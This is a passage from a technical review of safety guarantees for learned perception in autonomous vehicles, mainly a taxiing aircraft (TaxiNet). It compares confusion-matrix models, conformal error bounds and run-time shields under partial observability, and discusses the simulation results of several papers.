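the same condition also holds for the state probabilities after any scenario without a failure, $xA_i/(1 - x \cdot b_i)$. A solver checks this for all possible $x$. If it holds and the aircraft starts within the limit, each further scenario adds a risk of at most $\epsilon$, whatever the order in which the light changes. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the total risk over ten scenarios is at most 9.6%. Within a scenario, the model still treats the pictures as independent.

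### Checking the model against new data

An aircraft may also move to an airport where the error rates are different. Peper and colleagues test whether an existing model still fits. They first build a model in which each error probability lies within an interval, and use a model checker to find the lowest probability of safety, $1-\beta$, that these intervals allow. They then record runs in the new environment and calculate how likely the new error rates are to lie within the old intervals.

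For each state, the calculation starts by treating all possible error rates as equally plausible and updates this distribution with the new counts. A program then draws many possible sets of error rates from the updated distribution and counts how many lie within the intervals. Suppose a state has only two possible labels, and the original data put its error rate between 3% and 8%:

| New pictures | Errors | Probability that the new rate is within the interval |
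|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 74% |
| 100 | 15 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | over 99.9% |

A low value can mean that the environment has changed or that there are too few new pictures. If the whole model fits with probability $1-\gamma$, the guarantee is nested: with confidence $1-\gamma$, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least $1-\beta$.

The calculation gives one value for each state, but Peper and colleagues need one for the whole model. They use the median because they consider the lowest value too sensitive to states with little data. This weakens the guarantee considerably, because nearly half of the states can fit badly without affecting the median, and these may be the states closest to an accident. Their theorem requires the whole model to fit, so the median does not satisfy it. Even the lowest value seems too high. If 100 states each fit with an independent probability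 of 0.99, the probability that they all fit is only 37%.

The test also can't detect whether errors come in long runs, because it counts each frame separately. A new camera whose errors do come in long runs will pass if its average error rate is the same as the old one's.

### Bounding the error instead

A designer can avoid assigning probabilities to individual errors by bounding their size. Conformal prediction derives such a bound from past errors. Suppose engineers have measured $N$ errors and sorted them by size. If the next error comes from the same source, so that every ordering of the $N+1$ errors is equally likely, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ it is no larger than the error with rank

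$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 measured errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. The rule works for any distribution of errors.

Successive frames do not meet the condition, because their order matters. One solution is to compute a separate bound for each of the $T$ time steps, each with an allowed failure probability of $\alpha/T$. For 50 steps and an overall confidence of 95%, this takes at least 999 recorded runs, and with exactly 999 the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step. Another solution needs fewer runs because it treats each run as a single data point, represented for example by its largest error. Then 19 runs are enough for a 95% bound, and the errors within a run may depend on one another in any way.

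The next step is a reachability analysis like Julian and Kochenderfer's for VerticalCAS, covering every state that the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within the bound. Take an aircraft at distance $x_t$ from the centreline that estimates this distance with error $v_t$ and corrects half of the estimate:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_t + v_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}v_t.$$

If the aircraft starts on the centreline and the error never exceeds $b$, it always stays within $b$ of the centreline. With a bound of 2 m, the aircraft therefore stays on a taxiway with a limit of 8 m, even if glare pushes every estimate in the same direction.

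A single error bound for all states is often too pessimistic. Suppose the error is at most 2 m when the aircraft is within 4 m of the centreline, but up to 10 m when it is farther away. The proof fails with a single bound of 10 m but succeeds with a separate bound for each region, because the aircraft never gets more than 2 m from the centreline and so never enters the region with large errors.

Geng and colleagues use such state-dependent bounds. They choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, which tries many divisions and keeps improving the best ones. The confidence level can vary between regions, as long as the whole run meets the required level. If the vehicle's possible positions cover two regions, the analysis has to follow both cases. The number of cases can grow quickly, so they merge similar ones, which keeps the computation manageable but makes the set of possible states a little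 larger.

The method produced significantly smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier method whose bounds depend on time instead of the state. This was true in both tests, one on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to gain momentum between two hills and estimates its position from pictures, and the other on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

Error bounds suit systems that can tolerate some error, especially if the network's output is a number. A bound depends on the network's largest errors, so TaxiNet's average error of 1.2 m, though small compared with the 8 m limit, doesn't show whether a bound would be useful. Confusion matrices are better for comparing designs and for systems whose occasional errors are too large to bound usefully, provided that separate matrices cover the main shared causes of error. DeepDECS is useful if the controller can still be changed.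 The belief update of Schäfers and colleagues is useful if a history of pictures helps and good average performance is enough. If the network's inputs are the state itself, as in the models of Yan and colleagues, exact preimages make this estimation unnecessary.

Choosing between a conformal bound and a confusion matrix is harder for very small risks. A conformal bound that holds with probability 0.999999 requires at least 999,999 recorded runs. A confusion matrix can give a risk estimate of one in a million from a few thousand pictures, but only by multiplying probabilities as if the errors were independent.

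## How can a run-time filter block unsafe actions when the state is uncertain?

A shield filters out unsafe actions, so it can stop a vehicle from acting on a wrong label, whereas a confusion matrix only shows how often perception goes wrong. Designers usually start with a shield for an agent that can observe its state, then adapt it for an agent that can't.

### A shield for a visible state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places for the filter. Before the controller, it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from. After the controller, it leaves safe choices alone and overwrites unsafe ones. In both places the shield is a map $\Omega$ that gives each state $s$ a set $\Omega(s)$ of permitted actions. Scarbro and Mangal derive this map from a safe set $C$:

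$$\Omega(s) = \Big\{ a : \sum_{s' \in C} T(s,a,s') \ge \gamma \Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable probability of being in $C$ one step later, not the discount factor. Suppose an aircraft is near the right edge of a taxiway in gusty wind. Turning right keeps it on the taxiway with probability 0.1, going straight with probability 0.95 and turning left with probability 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the shield permits going straight or turning left, and with $\gamma = 1$ it permits only turning left.

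The safe set $C$ has to exclude accidents and also states from which an accident is unavoidable, such as a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall. $C$ should therefore contain only states from which some policy can keep the system inside $C$. If the shield always permits at least one action while the system is in $C$, the probability of staying in $C$ for $H$ steps is at least $\gamma^H$.

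*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for shields that look further ahead. It defines the risk of an action as the lowest probability of failure within $n$ steps that any policy can achieve after that action. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a fixed limit $r$. The probability of failure within $H$ steps is then at most $1-(1-r)^H$, or 18% for $r = 0.01$ and $H = 20$. Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one in the same state, which gives no such bound because even the safest action may be very risky. With a fixed limit, however, an agent can get stuck in a state where the shield permits no action, and the bound assumes that this never happens.

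### From a state to a belief

If the agent has only a belief $b$, the shield can add up the belief in all states where an action would be safe:

$$\phi_a(b) = \sum_{s \,:\, a \in \Omega(s)} b(s).$$

A run-time filter, or shield, can score each action by the probability that it is safe under the current belief, and permit the action if this score is at least a threshold $\beta$. Suppose an aircraft's belief is 0.05 for the left side of the taxiway, 0.85 for the centre and 0.10 for the right. A left turn is unsafe only on the left, a right turn is unsafe only on the right, and going straight is always safe. The scores are then 0.95 for "left", 0.90 for "right" and 1 for "straight", so at $\beta = 0.95$ the shield blocks only the right turn.

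Uncertainty can leave an agent with no permitted action even if every state has a safe one. Suppose the aircraft is about to run off one edge of the taxiway, and both edges are equally likely. The only safe action is a left turn or a right turn, depending on the edge. Each turn scores 0.5, "straight" scores 0, and the shield blocks all three.

The belief depends on emission probabilities that nobody knows exactly for a camera. A shield can avoid this problem by discarding the probabilities, by using a prediction set instead of a belief, or by checking every belief consistent with the test data.

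### Keeping only the possible states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that discards the probabilities and tracks only the support of the belief, which is the set of states with a probability above zero. After each action and percept, the new support contains every state that the action can reach from the old support and that can produce the percept. This update requires knowing only which transitions and percepts are possible.

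A run-time filter, or shield, can give an absolute guarantee using only the list of states the system might be in, called the support of its belief. A belief is *winning* if some policy starting from it never enters a forbidden state and reaches a goal with probability 1. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) stresses that transition probabilities do not affect which beliefs are winning, and beliefs with the same support are either all winning or all not. The shield permits an action only if every support that could follow is winning. An agent that obeys the shield never enters a forbidden state. If it also keeps trying every permitted action, it eventually reaches the goal, though there is no limit on how long this takes. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) applies the same idea to a planner that searches for actions during operation.

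If the agent only has to avoid forbidden states, the list must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include some that never happen, because these only make the shield more cautious. One sentence in the paper by Carr and colleagues reverses this condition, but their definition is correct. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the list must be exact, since the only listed route to the goal could otherwise depend on a transition that never happens.

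This shield's weakness is that it treats a very unlikely state like a very likely one. The two-state detector sometimes reports "above" when the intruder is below, so "below" never leaves the support. Even after ten reports of "above" in a row, when the odds that the intruder is above are 3.4 million to one, the shield still blocks any action that would be unsafe if the intruder were below. Scarbro and Mangal found no winning support in their TaxiNet model. Scarbro and colleagues point out that a taxiing system left running forever will often fail with probability 1, in which case no policy can win.

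A list of possible states taken from test data may also leave out a state only because the matching error never occurred in the tests. TaxiNet gave none of the 2,101 pictures with a left heading the label "right". A shield that treated this error as impossible would rule out a left heading after every "right" label, but the test results are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.18% at 95% confidence.

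### Acting on a prediction set

The shield of Scarbro and colleagues needs neither emission probabilities nor a belief. Conformal prediction turns the classifier's output into a set of states that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in *every* state of this set:

$$\hat\Omega(K) = \bigcap_{s \in K} \Omega(s).$$

If the set contains "centre" and "right", for example, the shield blocks a right turn. Scarbro and colleagues see it as an advantage that the shield does not need a belief, since many real systems do not compute one. The drawback is that the shield processes each picture separately and gives every state in the set equal weight.

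The shield is meant to ensure that any action it permits has a risk of at most $r$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but Scarbro and colleagues state that they have not established this guarantee. Even this guarantee would be optimistic, because the definition of risk assumes perfect perception and the safest possible policy from the next step on. The coverage of $1-\alpha$ applies to pictures from the same source as the calibration data. They describe that source as an agent that acts at random without a shield, although in their experiment they placed a simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway. A shielded agent goes to different places and therefore sees different pictures. They propose collecting new pictures with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work, along with a bound for a whole run.

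Even with matching data, the coverage is an average over all pictures, including those that leave the agent stuck, so it can be lower on the pictures where the agent can act. Suppose the set misses the true state for 5% of all pictures, and the agent is stuck on 80% of all pictures. Large sets cause most of the blocking and rarely miss, so the misses might all fall among the other 20%. A quarter of the permitted actions would then be based on a set that omits the true state.

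### From counts to intervals

Scarbro and Mangal keep the probabilities but calculate with a range for each one. Suppose the test data contain $n$ pictures of state $s$, and the network gave $k$ of them the label $o$. The Clopper–Pearson interval for $Z(o \mid s)$ runs from $Z^-$ to $Z^+$, where

$$\Pr[\,X \ge k \mid Z^-\,] = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \Pr[\,X \le k \mid Z^+\,] = \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

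and $X$ is the number of such labels among $n$ independent pictures. In words, a rate below $Z^-$ would make a count as high as $k$ too unlikely, and a rate above $Z^+$ would make a count as low as $k$ too unlikely. If $k = 0$ the interval starts at 0, and if $k = n$ it ends at 1. Scarbro and Mangal chose this method because it contains the true rate with at least the stated probability for any sample size. The shorter Wilson interval can fall below its stated probability, especially for rates near 0 or 1.

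The shield's guarantee needs *all* the intervals to contain their true rates at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval fails is no more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. The TaxiNet model has 16 states and 16 percepts, and so 256 intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them together, each may fail with a probability of only 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. This makes them considerably wider:

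| Test result | A single 95% interval | One of 256 intervals with 95% joint confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors in 100 pictures | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0.5% to 18.2% |
| 50 errors in 1,000 pictures | 3.7% to 6.5% | 2.8% to 8.1% |

The union bound is cautious because it ignores how the counts depend on each other. Scarbro and Mangal note that the intervals could be shorter if their failures were independent, but the gain would be tiny, since the permitted failure probability would rise only from 0.000195 to 0.000200. A larger gain would require a joint region for all the labels of a state, which can include the constraint that their probabilities add up to one.

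The resulting model is an interval POMDP, and $\lambda$ is the probability, over possible test sets, that all its intervals contain the true probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal report a significance level of 0.05 for their experiments. In their proof's notation, this is the total across all intervals, so $\lambda = 0.95$. If they applied 0.05 to each interval separately, the union bound would give no guarantee for TaxiNet, because its 256 intervals would bound the probability of an error only by 256 × 0.05 = 12.8, which is greater than 1.

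### Why the exact set of beliefs becomes unmanageable

When each rate is given as a range, a single history leads to many possible beliefs. An exact shield would permit an action only if its score were at least $\beta$ for every one of these beliefs.

Predicting the effect of an action is easy because the calculation is linear and keeps a flat-sided set of beliefs flat-sided. Updating on a percept is harder, because the Bayes update multiplies the probability of each state by an uncertain rate and then divides by the total, which can make the set non-convex. The update also multiplies the number of corners, since the worst case for an action may combine any corner of the old set with the lower or upper end of the rate interval for each state. With 16 states, a single belief can therefore lead to $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ worst-case candidates after one percept and 4.3 billion after two.

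Scarbro and Mangal replace this set with a belief envelope, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. Their envelope stores the lowest and highest possible probability of each state. For TaxiNet this takes 32 numbers, however long the run lasts.

### Updating the envelope

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, and standard software solves it efficiently. To find a state's new upper limit, the program searches all beliefs in the old envelope and all permitted rates for the combination that makes that state most probable. This calculation takes four steps.

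1. *Predict.* After action $a$, the probability of each next state $s$ is $y_s = \sum_{r} T(r,a,s)\,b(r)$, which is already linear.
2. *Tighten the rates.* The probabilities of all percepts in a state add up to one. If the other percepts have a total probability of at most 0.3, for example, the observed one has at least 0.7. This can shrink the interval for the rate $w_s$ of the observed percept.
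3. *Multiply.* The update needs the product $u_s = y_s w_s$, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. The McCormick relaxation replaces it with four linear inequalities. If $y$ lies between $L$ and $U$ and $w$ between $w^-$ and $w^+$, then

$$\begin{aligned} u &\ge w^- y + L w - L w^-, & \quad u &\ge w^+ y + U w - U w^+, \\ u &\le w^- y + U w - U w^-, & \quad u &\le w^+ y + L w - L w^+. \end{aligned}$$

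The first inequality holds because $(y-L)(w-w^-)$ can't be negative, and the others follow in the same way from the other limits. Together they allow values slightly above or below the true product. For example, if $y$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $w$ is between 0.7 and 0.9, then at $y=0.5$ and $w=0.8$ the inequalities allow anything from 0.39 to 0.41, while the true product is 0.40.

4. *Normalise.* The new belief is $u_s$ divided by the sum of all the $u$ values, and division is not linear either. The Charnes–Cooper transformation multiplies every variable by the same unknown factor $t$, chosen so that the scaled $u$ values add up to one. The scaled $u_s$ is then the new belief itself. A constraint such as $u_s \le 0.3$ becomes $t u_s \le 0.3\,t$, which is linear if the program treats $t u_s$ and $t$ as its variables. This step loses no accuracy.

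The shield again finds the lower and upper limit of every state. It then solves one more linear program for each action to find the lowest score $\phi_a$ in the new envelope, and permits the action if that score is at least $\beta$. The extra beliefs in the envelope can only make the shield block more actions.

Scarbro and Mangal measured the effect of this caution in 200 TaxiNet runs by comparing the envelope with a large sample of possible beliefs. The lowest score in the sample was on average about 0.05 higher than the lowest score in the envelope. At $\beta = 0.95$, a difference of this size can change whether the shield blocks an action. For larger models, where the linear programs take too long, they propose a shield that tracks only a sample of 500 possible beliefs. This shield can miss the worst belief, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

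### An example with two states

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states that never change. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the test data give these intervals for the percepts $o$ and $\bar o$:

| | Rate of $o$ | Rate of $\bar o$ | Rate of $o$ after tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| State 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

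The agent now receives the percept $o$. The new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old belief was 0.4, state 1 rarely produces $o$ and state 2 often does. It is highest in the opposite case:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.538, \qquad \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.871.$$

If an action is safe only in state 1, its worst-case score is 0.538. This is below the threshold $\beta = 0.6$, so the shield blocks the action. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate a belief of 0.727 and permit it.

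A second percept can change the decision. Another $o$ raises the range to 0.671–0.968, and the shield permits the action. If the second percept is $\bar o$, the range widens to 0.127–0.771.

The range is this wide partly because the envelope lets the rates change within their intervals at every step. The lower limit of 0.127 requires state 1 to produce $o$ with probability 0.7 at the first step and 0.9 at the second. If the rates were unknown but constant, the range after $o$ and $\bar o$ would be only 0.200 to 0.663. Scarbro and Mangal chose the wider range so that the guarantee also holds when the rates drift within their intervals. With this choice, the shield also doesn't have to go back over the whole history at every step.

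### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose the system starts in the safe set $C$ and takes only permitted actions. If all the intervals contain the true rates, each action is safe in the true state with probability at least $\beta$. A safe action then keeps the system in $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$. Multiplying over $H$ steps gives the guarantee

$$\Pr_{D}\Big[ \Pr(\text{the system stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H \Big] \ge \lambda,$$

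where $D$ is the test data. The outer probability covers the luck of the test data, and the inner one covers what happens in a run.

With $\beta = 0.95$, $\gamma = 1$ and $H = 20$, the inner bound is $0.95^{20} = 0.358$. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the system has at least a 36% probability of staying safe for 20 steps. No regulator would accept this as a safety case for an aircraft, since it allows failure in up to 64% of runs. The bound is also loose, as the simulated TaxiNet system avoided failure in 66% to 73% of runs at this threshold. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, where the chosen action scores exactly $\beta$ and any action outside $\Omega(s)$ immediately leads out of $C$.

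A higher threshold gives a much better guarantee but requires better perception. The table shows the threshold for several levels of safety over 20 steps with $\gamma = 1$. The last column shows how many consecutive "above" reports from the two-state detector would raise the belief from 0.5 to the threshold, if the detector's error rates were known exactly.

| Guaranteed safety over 20 steps | Required $\beta$ | Reports of "above" in a row |
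|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.95 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.9947 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.9995 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 0.99995 | 7 |

Until the reports arrive, the shield blocks every action that is safe only if the intruder is above. This isn't a failure under the guarantee, because a stuck system can still be inside $C$. However, an aircraft in the air can't stop and wait as one on a taxiway can.

The proof also seems to need failure to be permanent, as it is in the test models. Otherwise, part of an action's score could come from unsafe states that the action leads back into $C$, and the bound would overstate the protection of a system that is still safe. The theorem covers only the finite model with its known transition probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal leave to other methods the error from dividing a continuous taxiway into classes.

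### When conditions change

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways operation can differ from the test data. In a control-based shift, a new controller or shield takes the system to different states, but each state still produces percepts at the same rates. In a deployment shift, the emission probabilities change, for example because of a dirty lens or a different airport.

A control-based shift alone can break the conformal guarantee. Suppose the prediction set contains the true state for 99% of pictures taken near the centreline and 70% of those taken near the edge. If 90% of the calibration pictures come from near the centreline, the average coverage is 96.1%. If the controller then spends half its time near the edge, coverage falls to 84.5%, even with the same camera and network. Corrections exist for some such shifts, but Scarbro and colleagues did not apply one. A deployment shift can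 also break the guarantee.

| Change | Support-based shield | Conformal shield | Interval shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different states visited | guarantee holds | guarantee can fail | guarantee holds |
| Emission probabilities change within the intervals | holds if no new percept becomes possible | can fail | holds |
| Emission probabilities leave the intervals | holds if no new percept becomes possible | can fail | can fail |

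The interval model can handle a control-based shift because it has separate rates for each state, but this holds only approximately when the taxiway is discretised. Suppose the network mislabels 40% of pictures taken near the boundary of the "centre" class and 5% of those taken in its middle. If 10% of the test pictures for this class come from near the boundary, the measured error rate is 8.5%. If a controller spends half of its time in this class near the boundary, the error rate would be 22.5%. This would appear in the model as a change in the emission probabilities, although only the controller has changed.

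Clopper–Pearson intervals also protect poorly against a deployment shift, because they account only for the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of test pictures. Suppose the original error rate was 5% and a new camera raises it to 8%. A single 95% interval from 100 pictures would include the new rate, but one from 1,000 pictures would not. More data therefore make the model more accurate for the old conditions but less likely to cover new ones. Peper and colleagues use a validation test that checks whether new rates still fit the old intervals. They preferred it to a standard significance test, which would only detect that the two environments differ, even if the difference were harmless.

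An interval estimated from pooled data can be too narrow to cover changes in lighting. Pooling the bright and dark TaxiNet pictures of an aircraft on the centreline with a straight heading gives an average error rate of 31%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 33%. This interval excludes both the rate for bright pictures (4.4%) and the rate for dark ones (55.4%). A designer could instead use an interval from 4% to 56%. Because the envelope lets rates vary within their intervals at every step, the guarantee would then cover long runs of errors in the dark, provided that the intervals for the other states were widened in the same way. But with intervals this wide, a single picture would provide little information about the heading, and the shield would block many more actions.

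## Which filters kept the test systems safe, and at what cost?

A stricter shield prevents some accidents, but it also stops some runs that would have ended safely. Scarbro and Mangal measured both effects in simulations of four small systems:

| System | Task | States | Percepts | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | keep an aircraft near the centreline | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | move around a 7 × 7 grid without hitting an obstacle | 50 | 3 | 25 |
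| CartPole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | move around a 7 × 7 grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

Each system has its own controller, a neural network that learned by trial and error, without a shield, to survive until the last step. It chooses each action based on the last ten percepts and actions. If the shield blocks that action, a random permitted one replaces it. A run fails if the system reaches a failure state, such as leaving the taxiway, gets stuck if the shield blocks every action, and counts as safe if neither happens before the last step. Scarbro and Mangal simulated 200 runs for each setting.

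They compared five shields:

- the envelope shield, which checks every belief consistent with the error intervals,
- the sampling shield, which checks 500 of these beliefs,
- the single-belief shield, which treats the estimated error rates as exact,
- the memoryless shield, which uses only the latest percept,
- the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues, which tracks only which states are possible.

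All the filters except the support-based shield have a threshold $\beta$, the lowest acceptable probability that an action is safe. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values between 0.5 and 0.95.

### Random and worst-case perception

The TaxiNet percepts follow the error counts of the real network on taxiway pictures. For CartPole, Scarbro and Mangal trained a deliberately inaccurate network. The percepts in Obstacle and Refuel come from a hand-written rule with artificial noise instead of a network, so these two systems are weaker evidence about camera-based perception. Scarbro and Mangal also made Refuel harder, because a trained controller solved the original almost perfectly. In their version, the percepts no longer directly show whether the agent has crashed or has any fuel left.

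The shields use only an interval for each emission probability, but a simulation needs exact values. Under random perception, each run draws a valid set of probabilities and keeps it to the end. Under worst-case perception, a program searches in advance for the set that causes the most failures, and every run uses the set it finds.

This search is rough. For three of the systems, it tries ten candidates in each of ten rounds and scores each candidate on only five runs. It also looks for the worst case for the envelope shield, where that shield is available, and reuses the result for the other shields. This may be why "worst-case" perception was sometimes easier than random perception. On Obstacle, for example, the single-belief shield failed in 16% of runs under random perception and 12% under worst-case perception.

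### The settings with the fewest failures

The table shows each shield at the threshold where it failed least often. Each entry gives the percentages of failed, stuck and safe runs, in that order.

| System | Shield | Random perception | Worst-case perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 27 / 34.5 / 38.5 |
| | Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 34.5 / 22 / 43.5 |
| | Single-belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 37.5 / 14 / 48.5 |
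| | Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 |
| | Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 3.5 / 96.5 / 0 |
| Obstacle | Envelope | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 7.5 / 78.5 / 14 |
| | Sampling | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 8.5 / 79 / 12.5 |
| | Single-belief | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 12 / 56.5 / 31.5 |
| | Memoryless | 1 / 99 / 0 | 2 / 98 / 0 |
| | Support-based | 1 / 99 / 0 | 2 / 98 / 0 |
| CartPole | Sampling | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
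| | Single-belief | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| | Memoryless | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| | Support-based | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel | Sampling | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 89 / 11 |
| | Single-belief | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0 / 58.5 / 41.5 |
| | Memoryless | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 94.5 / 5 |

On TaxiNet under random perception, the envelope shield failed in 25.5% of runs, compared with 35.5% for the single-belief shield. This advantage is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (20–32% and 29–43%) and the two rates come from different thresholds. With both thresholds at $\beta = 0.95$, the envelope shield failed in 34% of runs and the single-belief shield in 35.5%. The difference at that threshold was larger under worst-case perception, with failure rates of 27% and 37.5%.

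Another TaxiNet experiment varied the width of the error intervals. At $\beta = 0.9$ under worst-case perception, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the envelope shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. But the single-belief shield completed 70% of these runs safely, compared with 53.5% for the envelope shield.

On Obstacle under random perception, the envelope shield clearly failed less often than the single-belief shield, but mostly because more of its runs got stuck, which ends a run before it can fail. Of the runs that did not get stuck, 28% failed with the envelope shield and 34% with the single-belief shield. If 80.5% of the single-belief shield's runs had got stuck, as with the envelope shield, and 34% of the rest had still failed, its overall failure rate would have been 6.6%, close to the envelope shield's 5.5%. The same calculation for TaxiNet gives the single-belief shield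 a failure rate of 33%, well above the envelope shield's 25.5%, so there the envelope shield seems to have improved the choice of actions as well.

On TaxiNet, the support-based shield blocks almost every run from the first step because no support is winning, yet up to 9% of its runs failed. One possible explanation is that runs start in a random state, which may be the failure state itself. This would happen in about 6% of TaxiNet runs, 2% of Obstacle runs and 1.2% of CartPole runs. These rates roughly match the failure rates of the shields that blocked nearly everything, and of most shields on CartPole. If this is right, some of the failures in the table are unrelated to the shields.

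### The settings with the most safe runs

Choosing each threshold for the most safe runs changes the ranking. These are the results under random perception, again as failed, stuck and safe:

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 20.5 / 48.5 / 31 | not feasible |
| Sampling | 39 / 1 / 60 | 21.5 / 46 / 32.5 | 0.5 / 81 / 18.5 |
| Single-belief | 36 / 1 / 63 | 30 / 28 / 42 | 0.5 / 37.5 / 62 |
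| Memoryless | 64 / 0 / 36 | 12.5 / 78 / 9.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | not feasible |

The single-belief shield now does best on TaxiNet and Obstacle. On TaxiNet, switching from it to the envelope shield results in about ten fewer failures per 100 runs, but also ten fewer safe runs.

On Refuel, the memoryless shield completed 97% of runs safely, far more than the shields with memory. It treats all states as equally likely before each percept, and many states have plenty of fuel, so at a low threshold it probably permits most actions. The single-belief shield can infer that fuel may be running out, and it blocked every action at some point in 37.5% of runs. Most of these runs would presumably have ended safely, since only 3% failed with the memoryless shield.

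The comparison includes no runs without a shield, so it is unclear how much the memoryless shield contributed to safety on Refuel, where the safe runs may be due almost entirely to the controller. The same problem affects CartPole, where at least 97% of runs ended safely with every shield.

### How much one percept reveals

Scarbro and Mangal explain the differences between systems mainly by how much a single percept reveals about the state. CartPole has as many percepts as states, and each percept nearly identifies the state even with the degraded network. Earlier percepts therefore add little information, and a simple shield is enough. In Obstacle, a percept covers about 17 states on average, and these states often require different actions. A memoryless shield can only allow risky actions or block almost everything, while a shield that tracks a belief over states can use earlier percepts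 to rule some out.

TaxiNet also has as many percepts as states, but its percepts are unreliable. If all three headings are equally likely beforehand, its confusion matrix gives a left heading a probability of only 70% after one "heading left" label. A memoryless shield with $\beta = 0.95$ would never allow an action that is safe only with that heading. If the heading stays the same, a second independent "heading left" label raises the probability to 90%, and a third raises it to 97%.

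The support-based shield can't use this repetition because it ignores probabilities. In Refuel, the percepts omit the facts that determine safety. A history helps there, but even a correct belief can leave too much doubt to permit any action.

### Where the envelope could not be computed

Scarbro and Mangal could not run the envelope shield on CartPole or Refuel, because it solves at least two linear programs per state at every step. On TaxiNet it took 83.1 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21.2 for the sampling shield and 0.0094 for the single-belief shield. The envelope shield would be fast enough there for one decision per second, but these times come from a server processor and exclude the camera network and the controller. The sampling shield ran on all four systems and took 384 milliseconds per decision on Refuel.

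The support-based shield does its heavy computation in advance, but Refuel had too many supports to explore. A system with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible supports, or about $10^{103}$ for Refuel, although a run can reach only some of them. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a large model into smaller ones, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. The paper reports that this kept agents safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods could handle. This method might make Refuel feasible, but it would not help on TaxiNet, because no support there is winning.

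### The conformal shield

Scarbro and Mangal tested the conformal shield separately, because it needs a prediction set for each picture. They kept the TaxiNet motion model and controller but took the perception data from the simulated robot of Scarbro and colleagues. The results under random perception were:

| Shield | Fewest failures | Most safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5 / 85.5 / 2 | 75 / 0 / 25 |
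| Envelope | 32 / 46 / 22 | 32 / 46 / 22 |
| Sampling | 48 / 26 / 26 | 50 / 21 / 29 |
| Single-belief | 47 / 15 / 38 | 47 / 15 / 38 |

At its safest setting, the conformal shield stopped most runs, and most of those it let continue failed. At its lowest confidence level it stopped none, but three quarters failed. Scarbro and Mangal tested it at only three confidence levels (95%, 99% and 99.5%), compared with six thresholds for the other shields, so a level between those three may give a better compromise. The paper states 200 runs for each of the other three shields, but their uncertainty intervals are wide enough to suggest 100.

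Scarbro and colleagues had obtained more favourable results with the same kind of shield. They collected 5,500 pictures from the simulated robot and used PRISM to calculate the probabilities of failing and getting stuck over up to 30 steps. Their baseline was a shield that always treats the network's label as correct and never gets stuck. With 95% prediction sets, the conformal shield completed more runs safely than the baseline. At higher confidence levels it generally failed less often, but it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs safely.

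A 95% prediction set thus looks useful in one paper and poor in the other, partly because the baseline of Scarbro and colleagues ignores perception errors, while the later shields track a belief. The papers also choose actions differently. Scarbro and colleagues analysed the worst permitted action, a random one and the safest one, whereas Scarbro and Mangal used a trained controller with random replacements.

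The motion models must also differ. In the earlier one, the vehicle carries out the wrong action 10% of the time, so an aircraft already heading left could always turn further left by accident and fail. The underlying shield in the later paper permits only actions that are certain to be safe in the true state, and no action would be if such accidents were possible.

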